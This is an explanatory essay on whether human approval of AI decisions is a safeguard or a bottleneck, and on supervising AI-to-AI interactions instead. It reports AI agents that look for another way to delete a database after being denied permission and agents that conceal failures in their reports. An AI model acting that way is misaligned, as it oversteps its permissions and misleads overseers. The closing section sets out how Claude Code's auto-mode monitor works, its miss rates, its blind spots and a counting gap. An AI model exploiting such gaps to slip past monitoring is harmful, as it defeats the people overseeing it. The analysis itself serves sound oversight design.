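# Human review of AI decisions: safeguard or bottleneck, and whether people should supervise AI-to-AI interactions instead

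## What "human in the loop" and AI-to-AI interaction mean

"Human in the loop" means that an AI system's action or decision takes effect only after a person approves it. Some officials and companies say that approving each case slows AI down too much, and that people should instead watch how AI systems interact with one another. Others want people to keep deciding wherever a mistake could deprive someone of their income, health, liberty or life. Still others think the human approvals organisations now collect protect nobody.

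Part of the disagreement is about what "human in the loop" means. *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, an article from FedScoop, a news site on US federal technology, describes a human in the loop as a staff member who controls whether an AI tool starts or stops an action. Someone who controls the start can hold up the action by doing nothing, while someone who controls only the stop has to notice a problem and act in time.

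### In, on and out of the loop

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), the advocacy group Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three categories that also apply to other kinds of AI. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

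For benefits, loans or medical care, the practical difference between having a person in, on or out of the loop is what happens when that person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the claim waits until they act. With a person on the loop, the decision goes ahead unless they step in before it takes effect or before the damage becomes permanent. With people out of the loop, nobody approves or watches individual decisions as the system makes them, though somebody wrote the rules beforehand and somebody may hear an appeal months later.

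The same machine can move from one category to another. In 2010, South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry robots along its border with North Korea to test them. The robot detects people with heat and motion sensors, and soldiers at a command post decide whether it fires. This setup has a human in the loop, but an engineering journal reported that the robot also has an automatic mode.

A label can also overstate how much control a person has. The American C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and an army publication described an operator who certifies each target. The military analyst Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said the operator had a veto but only half a second to use it, and would rarely challenge what looked like the machine's better judgment. This reluctance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other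 evidence shows it is wrong. Human Rights Watch therefore treated weapons with very little human supervision as effectively out of the loop.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further operator action after activation, according to text quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous. Before that revision, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within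 the time and area its commander intended must break off or get more input from the operator. Getting operator input is a form of escalation, which means handing a case from an automated process to a person. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described "autonomous weapons" as a term without an agreed meaning.

Civilian definitions tend to be looser. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined human in the loop as a person's ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, according to *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the law firm Kramer Levin's summary of the group's 2019 guidelines. This is much weaker than requiring a person's approval, and the group thought even the ability to intervene was often impossible or undesirable.

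Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match oversight to risk, with a human in the loop for medium and high risk and on the loop for low risk. In their on-the-loop example, from drug trials, software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on those it cannot classify or whose seriousness is in doubt. They add a third model, human in command, in which people keep final authority over the system. This model is hard to tell from human in the loop because their examples of the two look like the same job. The person in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects the software's safety predictions, and the person in the loop is a researcher who reviews its choice of trial participants.

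### Three traditions behind one phrase

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation and process control, an operator watches machinery that mostly runs itself and steps in to prevent harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a human authorises a grave act. In machine learning, people act more like teachers, labelling data or rating outputs so that developers can improve a model. A company could truthfully advertise humans in the loop in this last sense even if nobody checks its AI's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the three traditions have now merged, so that a person who approves an AI agent's steps guards against accidents, authorises consequential actions and may also be supplying training data.

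### AI agents, and what passes between them

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one, whereas a basic chatbot gives one answer to one request. An agent is usually built around a language model. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a database search, an email account and a payment form. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

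Putting a person in the loop here means pausing the cycle before certain steps to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who click through one permission prompt after another until they stop paying attention to what they are approving. This is called approval fatigue, and it happens because nearly all the requests are harmless.

Developers also divide a task among several agents. One plans, another carries out the plan, a third evaluates the result, and an orchestrating agent assigns the work. One agent can pass information to another through a message, a file or a new row in a shared database, and the second agent treats it as part of its instructions or evidence. An AI-to-AI interaction occurs when one AI system acts on another's output before any person sees it. The two systems may belong to the same organisation or to unrelated parties.

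Mistakes spread the same way. Mitchell and colleagues list failures in which an agent leaves out information that the next one needs, does not request information it lacks, or conceals in its report that something went wrong. A person who reads only the final output may see no sign of these failures. One remedy is better records. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for an auditable chain from source data to final effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents.

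Records help only if someone can read them, and the number of agents is growing. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the business writer Tom Davenport (2026) estimates that a human can stay in the loop with perhaps fewer than ten agents. His figure is a rough guess, but any plausible correction would still leave it far below the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI had recently put to work on one mathematical problem.

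### Deciding, checking and supervising

"Human oversight" can refer to three jobs. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Software can do any one of these without doing the others.

A person who decides a case starts from the evidence and reaches their own conclusion, though software may have assembled the file or predicted an outcome. A person who checks a proposed decision starts from the machine's answer and decides whether to accept it. Rejecting or changing that answer is called an override. A person who supervises a process sees few individual cases, but monitors error rates, backlogs and complaints, adjusts the settings, and can switch the system off.

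An agency can turn a decider into a checker without changing anyone's job title by putting the machine's recommendation at the top of the screen. This matters because of anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed a view. Replacing checkers with supervisors changes which errors people can find. A supervisor can spot a pattern across a thousand files that no reviewer of single files would see, but can easily miss an error that appears in only one file.

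### What makes a decision role substantive

A role is substantive when the person in it has the information, time, skill and authority to decide differently from the machine. Regulators agree on most of that list. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published its own conditions in 2025. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary in *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), operators need the power to override, the freedom to use it without fear of repercussions, access to the relevant information through a clear interface, and expertise. Time belongs on the list too, as the C-RAM operator's half second shows. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may place a person in the loop who in practice has too little time and information.

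A reviewer needs all four to have a substantive role. An expert with the full file and time to read it doesn't have one if a manager reverses every override, and neither does a senior official with unlimited authority who sees only a score.

### An invented benefits agency

The agency in this example, its rules and its numbers are invented. The agency pays income support, receives 4,000 claims a day and runs three AI agents. Ana, a claimant, lost her job on 3 May. At the end of May, her former employer paid her $1,400 for unused holiday, which the agency's rules do not count as income.

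Ana's own agent, an app from a private company, files her claim using her dismissal letter and leaves out the holiday pay. The agency's eligibility agent applies the rules to the claim and finds that she qualifies for $1,100 a month. The fraud agent compares the claim with payroll records, finds a payment of $1,400 that the claim does not mention, and gives the case a risk score of 82 out of 100. The payment agent has a standing instruction to suspend any claim that scores above 70, so it suspends Ana's. These three AI-to-AI interactions take less than a minute. The outcome is wrong, although each agent did more or less what its designers intended.

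| Arrangement | Where the person stands | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A reviewer sees the proposed suspension before the payment agent acts, and approves or rejects it | The claim stays pending and Ana waits |
| Human on the loop | A supervisor watches the day's payments and suspensions on a screen, and can reverse one or halt the agent | The suspension stands |
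| Human out of the loop | Nobody watches; Ana learns of the suspension when the money fails to arrive, and can appeal | The suspension stands unless she appeals |

The labels leave out important details, such as where in the chain the reviewer sits. If the agency had placed its reviewer right after the eligibility agent, she would have approved a correct award, and the payment agent would then have suspended it without her review.

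Workload is another. Suppose the agency employs 20 reviewers for an eight-hour day. If they must approve every claim, each reviewer handles 200 a day and has two minutes and 24 seconds for each. If the agency escalates only the claims that score above 70, and these are 5% of the total, each reviewer gets ten a day and can spend 48 minutes on each, which is long enough to call Ana's employer. But the other 3,800 claims go through with no person involved, including any that the fraud agent wrongly scored as safe.

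Effective review also depends on what the reviewer can see. If her screen shows only "82, suspend", she has almost no basis for disagreeing, whereas a trained reviewer who can see the final payslip, with its line for holiday pay, can settle the matter in seconds.

The agency could also move its people to supervising the exchanges between the agents. A supervisor would work with an AI monitor, meaning an AI system that checks the actions or messages of other AI systems. The monitor might report that 60 of the day's suspensions were based on holiday pay, and the supervisor could then correct the fraud agent for all 60 claimants at once, which a reviewer looking at a single file could not do. This would work only if the payroll data identified holiday pay and the monitor detected the pattern, and there would be no pattern to detect if Ana's were the only such case that day.

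### Four positions and what divides them

Some US officials see human review as a bottleneck that should be removed from many tasks. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Transportation Department, told a conference that a person in the loop "will always be your limiting factor", FedScoop reported, though the decisions Saini wants to hand over are "benign" ones such as requests for documents. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, cited staffing, calling the human in the loop "untenable" after budget cuts. Rojas wants agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

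A second position is that people should remain responsible but supervise the traffic between AI systems instead of individual AI decisions, with AI monitors reading most of it. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news outlet, points to fraud models that may evaluate millions of transactions an hour and to agents that link tools and models with no human checkpoint.

Opponents of both want people to keep making the decisions, above all in high-stakes public systems. These are systems run by or for the state whose decisions affect a person's income, health, liberty or life. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of data protection authorities, said in a resolution that meaningful human oversight makes institutions more accountable and helps them find bias. Tiffany Swygert, an official at the US agency that runs Medicare, said the agency's work is too complex for AI to replace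 people.

The fourth position is that human sign-off is a false safeguard. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as an AI system takes over more of the thinking, its reviewer loses the first-hand command of the work needed to catch its errors. This worry goes back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation.

These positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist for organisations that automate decisions, accepts lighter oversight where the risk is low and demands more formal processes where it is high, and Saini would probably not object. They could still disagree about Ana. To an engineer, suspending a payment for a few days while someone looks into it may seem benign. It will not seem so to a claimant with rent due. Beyond that disagreement about stakes, the positions divide on questions that evidence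 and law can at least partly answer:

- Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, and does giving them more time, information or authority change how many they catch?
- Can an AI monitor find errors that the agents it watches have missed, or does it tend to miss the same ones?
- Can a supervisor step in before a fast-moving system has done its damage?
- What happened to the people on the receiving end when public agencies removed human review, and when they kept it?
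- How much human involvement does the law demand, and does a quick approval satisfy it?

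## The case that human review is the bottleneck

Ankur Saini, who called the human the "limiting factor", cited inspection figures for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the trucking regulator inside the Transportation Department. The agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year in an industry with around 7 million drivers, FedScoop reported, or one inspection for every 14 drivers. It expects that many fraudulent carriers escape its checks. AI agents could ask carriers for documents without waiting for an employee to start each request. People would have to get out of the loop for what Saini called "transformative use cases". But Saini would hand only benign decisions to AI, because the government must be able to explain and justify what it decides.

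Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who cited budget cuts, also set conditions at a summit in Washington in October 2026, as Will reported. He would let agents run without a person only at an agency that has a strong framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks, and keeps a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency would also limit the agents' privileges and continuously monitor its networks and tools. Rojas also wants national rules for AI, and cited railroads and nuclear energy as industries the country had regulated well. At the same summit, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

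Saini's argument would hold even at a well-funded agency, because the work AI agents produce can grow faster than any agency can hire staff. Rojas's argument would no longer hold if Congress restored the funding.

The most detailed figures on how fast that work can grow come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells agents. By August 2026, the agents that its staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week just to read what their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Reporting on the same company, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of session delays came from agents waiting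 for human input.

These numbers probably overstate how much work is lost to review. An agent waiting for input may need approval, or it may have finished and need a new task. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the company's paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Elapsed idle time is also not a good measure of lost work because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, it counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck.

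### How a nearly full queue becomes a long wait

The general argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. Suppose a reviewer can finish 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes on average, and new cases arrive at random. The average time a case spends in the system, including the review itself, is

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in cases per hour and the answer in hours.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system |
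|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

From the first row to the last, the workload rises by a third and the delay becomes 30 times as long. At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing. An agent that prepares cases faster increases arrivals without increasing the reviewer's capacity.

The formula is a special case of one that *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies to people who review AI drafts. The wait before a review starts is the product of three terms: the congestion factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use; the average review time; and (1 + c²)/2, where c² measures how much review times vary. The congestion factor rises steeply as ρ nears 100%. The table assumes c² = 1. If every review took exactly five minutes, c² would be zero and the wait would halve, so the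 ten hours in the bottom row would shrink to about five. An agency can therefore shorten its queue by making cases more alike, for instance by sending the complicated ones to a separate team.

Human review also limits how much AI can shorten a whole process. Say a procedure takes ten hours, of which six are work that AI can do 100 times faster and four are human review. The six hours shrink to less than four minutes, but the review still takes four hours, so the procedure runs about 2.5 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would hardly improve on that. Halving the review time as well would make the procedure nearly five times faster than the original. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, and it explains why people who have already automated the rest of a process focus on the reviewer.

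Both calculations count the delay that review causes but not the mistakes it prevents. They also assume that reviewers stay equally careful however long the queue gets.

### What reviewers do under pressure

In practice, reviewers can keep up by checking less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit on proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L the time each one needs, and C the time reviewers have. If V rises and C doesn't, reviewers have to spend less time on each output. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

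Reviewers don't have to be lazy or careless for this to happen. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer glances at an AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds

θ / (κK)

Here θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue, κ is how effectively a unit of review time removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so riskier drafts go through unread. In one simulation, risky drafts became more common, the queue grew, and the chance of error at which the reviewer would check a draft rose from 11% to 33%.

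*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. An official in Saini's position could reasonably ask what the public gains from a check that causes delay and becomes less thorough as the delay grows.

Dropping the check doesn't remove the human work, though, because some errors come back for repair. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which a person needs an hour to handle a case alone. With an AI draft, the person spends half an hour on review, and 15% of cases later return for repairs that average more than two hours. The AI route takes less human time, about 51 minutes per case, but in a moderately busy office it makes people wait longer, because an occasional long repair holds up everyone behind it. It shortens the wait only when cases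 arrive fast enough to fill more than about 76% of an all-manual team's time.

Removing review from the example altogether would save staff time overall if fewer than about 36% of the unchecked drafts came back, assuming repairs take as long as before. Most agencies would hope to do much better than that, so the case for removing review looks strong on staff time alone. But this calculation leaves out errors that never come back, such as when an agency wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, because they take no staff time.

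### The price of vigilance

Even an agency with enough reviewers has to keep them attentive, and this gets harder as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the model behind it and extend it. The reasoning goes as follows:

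1. The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. The employer can see whether the final answer was right, but not how hard the reviewer looked.
2. A reviewer who makes no effort passes on the AI's answer, which is right with probability 1 − p. Effort e costs the reviewer c(e) and catches an AI error with probability q(e), so accuracy rises to 1 − p(1 − q(e)).
3. If the employer pays R for each right answer, effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by R × p × q(e). A reviewer who cares only about money makes the effort if this is more than c(e).
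4. R therefore has to be at least c(e) / (p × q(e)). When p falls to a tenth of its former value, the payment has to become ten times as large.

As an invented example, suppose a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at $2 and catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in one case out of ten, the employer must pay $25 for each right answer to make checking worth the reviewer's effort. The payment rises to $250 if the AI is wrong once in a hundred cases, and to $2,500 if it is wrong once in a thousand. At one error in a hundred, the employer would spend roughly $31,000 for every mistake caught, because it also pays the reviewer for correctly approving the AI's right decisions.

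A rational organisation can respond to this in three ways, according to Wharton's summary of the research. It can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable tool because more frequent errors keep people attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of recruiters, in which a very good algorithm can produce worse joint results than a mediocre one.

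An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides some support for the claim about effort. People tried less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. But they still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgment.

The paradox supports the second way out for someone who thinks review is the bottleneck, at least where failures do little harm. It is less clear how far the paradox applies to government. Reviewers in the model have no professional pride, and the employer can't fine them because pay can't fall below zero. A salaried caseworker also doesn't earn a bonus for every correct file. Bastani and Cachon answer that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. This is plausible, but it is a claim about people's motives that the algebra can't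 establish.

The employer also has a cheaper option than the three on Wharton's list, which is to plant errors on purpose and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. Yin and colleagues show that this works in their model, and they prove that no payment based only on accuracy does. Random spot checks of ordinary cases fail too, since they reward effort only in the rare event that the AI was wrong. In the example above, the employer could plant an error in 5% of cases and pay $50 for each one the reviewer finds. This makes effort just worthwhile for the reviewer, and the bonuses cost the employer an average of $2 per case, however accurate the AI becomes. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. A benefits agency would also have to make sure it removed each one before it reached a claimant.

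Some agencies may prefer to keep reviewers until the AI has proved itself and then let them go, but it can be hard to know when it has. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which the people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are. Qi and Wang's own model suggests that overrating the AI is a worse mistake than underrating it. People who overrate an AI reduce their effort too much, and over some range a more capable system then makes the joint result worse.

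### The harm that waiting does

The bottleneck argument also has a moral side. Waiting for review harms people who are entitled to help and don't get it, even though review can look like the cautious default. The victims are even harder to see in trucking, because if a dishonest carrier stays on the road when nobody had time to ask for its papers, the people it endangers never appear in the regulator's files.

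Humans are not always better deciders than AI, Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, told Axios for *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*. Defenders of review tend to assume that they are. The same article quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying he has never heard anyone object to AI intercepting inbound missiles, a task where a slow response is useless.

Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply to the invented benefits agency. If human review takes ten days, they spend a total of 10,000 days without income, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. If an AI system instead decides immediately but wrongly refuses 2% of them, and each of those 20 people waits 60 days to win an appeal, the total is 1,200 days. By this measure, the AI system would have to wrongly refuse one applicant in six to do as much harm as the delay.

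The result depends heavily on what happens to the people the automated system refuses. If half of them never appeal and lose a year of support, the break-even error rate falls from about 17% to under 5%. Adding up days also treats a ten-day wait for six people as equal to a sixty-day wait for one, although savings or a relative might cover ten days and are much less likely to cover sixty. Opponents of automation have good reason to reject this way of counting.

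The calculation supports fast approvals much better than fast refusals. An agency could let the AI system grant clear claims at once and send every proposed refusal to a person. Most of the 1,000 applicants would be paid the same day, and the 20 would get a review before they lost anything. The agency would still make some wrong payments, and the claimants who received them would be in debt when it asked for the money back.

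### Is review what slows agencies down?

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) does not list human review of AI decisions among the obstacles it found to government AI. Those obstacles were a shortage of technical staff, a risk-averse culture, trouble with procurement and funding, and low public trust. The report drew on agencies' lists of their AI uses, federal job data, official memos, and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies, and people inside agencies ought to mention human review if it were the main obstacle.

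Brookings describes some delays that are much longer than a ten-hour queue. Agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Getting approval to collect feedback from users can take six to nine months under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Old systems and poor data management hold back modernisation in general. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills.

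Adoption has also grown quickly with reviewers still in place. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses in 2025, 69% more than the year before and about five times as many as in 2023. During this period, FedScoop described keeping a human in the loop as a practice found across the federal government.

This evidence has limits. Brookings asked what keeps agencies from adopting AI, while Saini was talking about what will hold an agent back once it is running. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still in a pilot or an earlier stage, so review may become the biggest constraint later. The agencies also report their own uses, and more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information. Outsiders could not tell from such records how many hours people spend on review or what they catch.

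Companies have run into a similar organisational problem. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who reported that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around the AI. This evidence again comes from a seller, but it fits Wharton's advice to have people judge when to trust the AI instead of checking everything. Removing reviewers from an otherwise unchanged process can backfire. Qi and Wang recount that the payments company Klarna boasted that its chatbot did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, but later brought people back because speed did not make up for the loss of empathy and service quality.

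In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel argues that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. On this view, speed may not be what an agency lacks, and clearing the queue faster would leave the quality of government about the same.

That leaves the staff shortage, which is the whole of Rojas's case. The shortage is real, but it was a choice. If a team can review 13.2 cases an hour and receives 11.9, the queue formula gives an average of 46 minutes in the system per case. If the agency then cuts one reviewer in eleven, capacity falls to 12 cases an hour and the average rises to ten hours, with no change to the AI or to the rule that a person must approve each case.

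The cuts may also have weakened the alternative to human review. Brookings notes that many of the government's AI specialists were recent hires in early 2025 and that employees still on probation are easier to dismiss, although nobody knows how many of the specialists left. Rojas would let agents run unattended only with careful network analysis and continuous monitoring, and an agency needs such specialists to set up either one.

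## The case for people supervising AI-to-AI work instead of single decisions

Rojas sets continuous monitoring as a condition, and another group bases its whole proposal on it. People would set limits in advance, watch for patterns and step in when exceptions arise, while AI monitors checked individual actions and messages.

### Brandwine's case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued for supervising AI-to-AI work instead of single decisions in a June 2026 interview with The Register, a technology news site. Human-in-the-loop oversight "isn't necessarily the gold standard", he said, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. People who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compares them to an emergency-room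 nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. This is called normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working.

The argument is about repetition, so it doesn't rule out using human approval sparingly. Someone who gets three unusual requests a week is not in the nurse's position. Amazon itself had senior engineers do extra reviews of AI-assisted software changes after incidents that internal documents linked to such changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

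For routine actions, Brandwine would rely on what he calls "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for the damage it does, including an outage caused by a script they never saw.

Google, Microsoft and IBM are making different points, although The Next Web presents them as agreeing with Amazon. Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, described a move from humans in the loop to an "AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans", but TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans* shows that he was talking about cybersecurity. He was presenting agents that find gaps in a company's threat detection and write new rules to fill them. Delay in that work gives an attacker more time, and a company can usually withdraw a bad detection rule, whereas a month without income is harder to make up for.

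Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) describes the "loop" in Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's essay as a cycle of improvement in which employees supply judgment, private tests measure whether the AI is getting better at the company's work, and the AI learns from the company's own records. Microsoft's position has little to do with approval, and a company that built all of this could still have a person approve every decision.

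IBM's position is closest to Brandwine's. The Next Web reports that IBM wants human accountability at every stage of AI development and warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". But IBM holds a different person responsible. IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* says that when oversight moves from in the loop to on the loop, the person accountable is whoever approved the use of the agents and the automated systems that govern them. In Ana's case, that would be the official who approved the whole arrangement, whereas Brandwine would hold the employee who deployed the payment agent responsible. IBM's answer suits AI-to-AI interactions better, because each of the agency's agents did roughly what its designers intended and the error came from the way they fitted together.

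But naming a responsible person doesn't give that person control. In an IBM survey (2026), two-thirds of technology chiefs said their companies hold them accountable for AI systems they don't fully control.

### Building supervision by exception

Supervision at the invented benefits agency would start with the agents' permissions. The Next Web reports that Amazon sets these in layers. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and further rules narrow those privileges to what the current task requires. The benefits agency could let its eligibility agent write an award but not pay it. The payment agent could pay awards and hold a payment for two days, but it could not suspend a claim. Ana's case would then have stopped at a two-day hold while a person looked at it.

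Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because instructions alone may not work. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. When denied permission, they look for another way to delete it. Brandwine's team got much better results by also explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service, though none of Amazon's measures is foolproof.

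The agency also needs a complete log that the agents cannot edit and that gives each agent its own identity. Amazon's logs record that an agent did something on behalf of Eric, not that Eric did it. Many agents instead use an employee's credentials, which shifts liability onto someone who never approved the action, as IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* points out. Ana's log would contain the eligibility agent's award, the fraud agent's score of 82, the payroll entry behind that score, and the standing instruction that made that score trigger a suspension.

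An AI monitor checks each action and each message between agents before it takes effect. Emre Kazim, who co-runs Holistic AI, a company in this field, sets out conditions for such monitors in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). The monitor must be independent of the systems it checks, people must write its rules and thresholds, and the systems' actions must be inspectable and reversible.

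Escalation rules specify in advance which cases the agents handle alone, which go to a person and which stop the system. A useful rule for the agency would be to escalate every case on which its agents disagree. They disagreed on Ana's claim, which the eligibility agent granted and the fraud agent marked as suspicious.

Escalation only brings up cases the software flags as unusual, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the rest. Apart from complaints and appeals, this is the agency's main way to find out what the monitor misses. Kazim objects that no serious technology leader considers a sampled audit real oversight of systems that change thousands of times a second. Sampling can't stop an error while it is happening, but the monitor can't report errors it fails to detect, so the agency needs some check that doesn't depend on it.

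Someone must also be able to halt the agents, and the agency has to decide which functions a halt stops. If it stops all payments, thousands of claimants lose their income because of a fault in the fraud agent. A better halt would stop new suspensions and let payments to existing claimants continue while staff look for the cause.

Supervisors would spend much of their remaining time on overall figures: suspensions by reason, appeals won, alerts per agent, and waiting times for escalated cases. From these they could notice the 60 suspensions over holiday pay and correct the rule behind them. Their own mistakes would also spread further than a reviewer's, because a supervisor who misunderstands holiday pay and writes that misunderstanding into a rule harms everyone the rule covers, not just the claimants in one pile of files.

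### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already uses much of this design. In its auto mode, an AI monitor replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic began making this the default in August 2026, as it announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The current rules, in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, work roughly as follows:

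1. The software applies the user's own rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one that allows any command, because they would let dangerous actions skip the monitor.
2. The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without a check, with a few exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the monitor, including commands that reach the network and messages to other agents.
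4. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

Users can't change these thresholds. If the agent is running unattended and there is nobody to prompt, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with its work. The software also blocks an action if the monitor fails to return a verdict.

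The monitor works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast filter flags actions, leaning towards blocking, and a slower check then uses reasoning to evaluate only the flagged ones. In an early version, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the two stages together could plausibly be 10% or 30%, and Anthropic has changed the monitor since.

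In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a programmer who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision and hostile instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it. This would be a serious weakness at the benefits agency, because the monitor would see a proposal to suspend Ana but not the payroll entry behind it, and could not tell that the $1,400 was holiday pay. It would also find that a standing instruction authorised the suspension. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the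 user authorised it. An agency would also need a monitor that checks whether the decision is right, which means giving it the evidence and accepting more risk of manipulation.

Auto mode has separate checks for work that one agent hands to another. The second agent, or subagent, receives its instructions as though they came from the user, so a task that no person requested can look authorised. Its monitor examines the task before the subagent starts, and can block it. The monitor then checks the subagent's actions as it works, and reviews the work and final report when it finishes. If the report looks suspicious, the first agent still receives it, with a warning attached. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that subagents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer work that no longer forms a single visible thread.

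The rules for returning to manual approval also have a gap, because they count only the actions that the monitor blocks. An agent could take several dangerous actions that the monitor wrongly allows, and none would count toward the return to manual approval.

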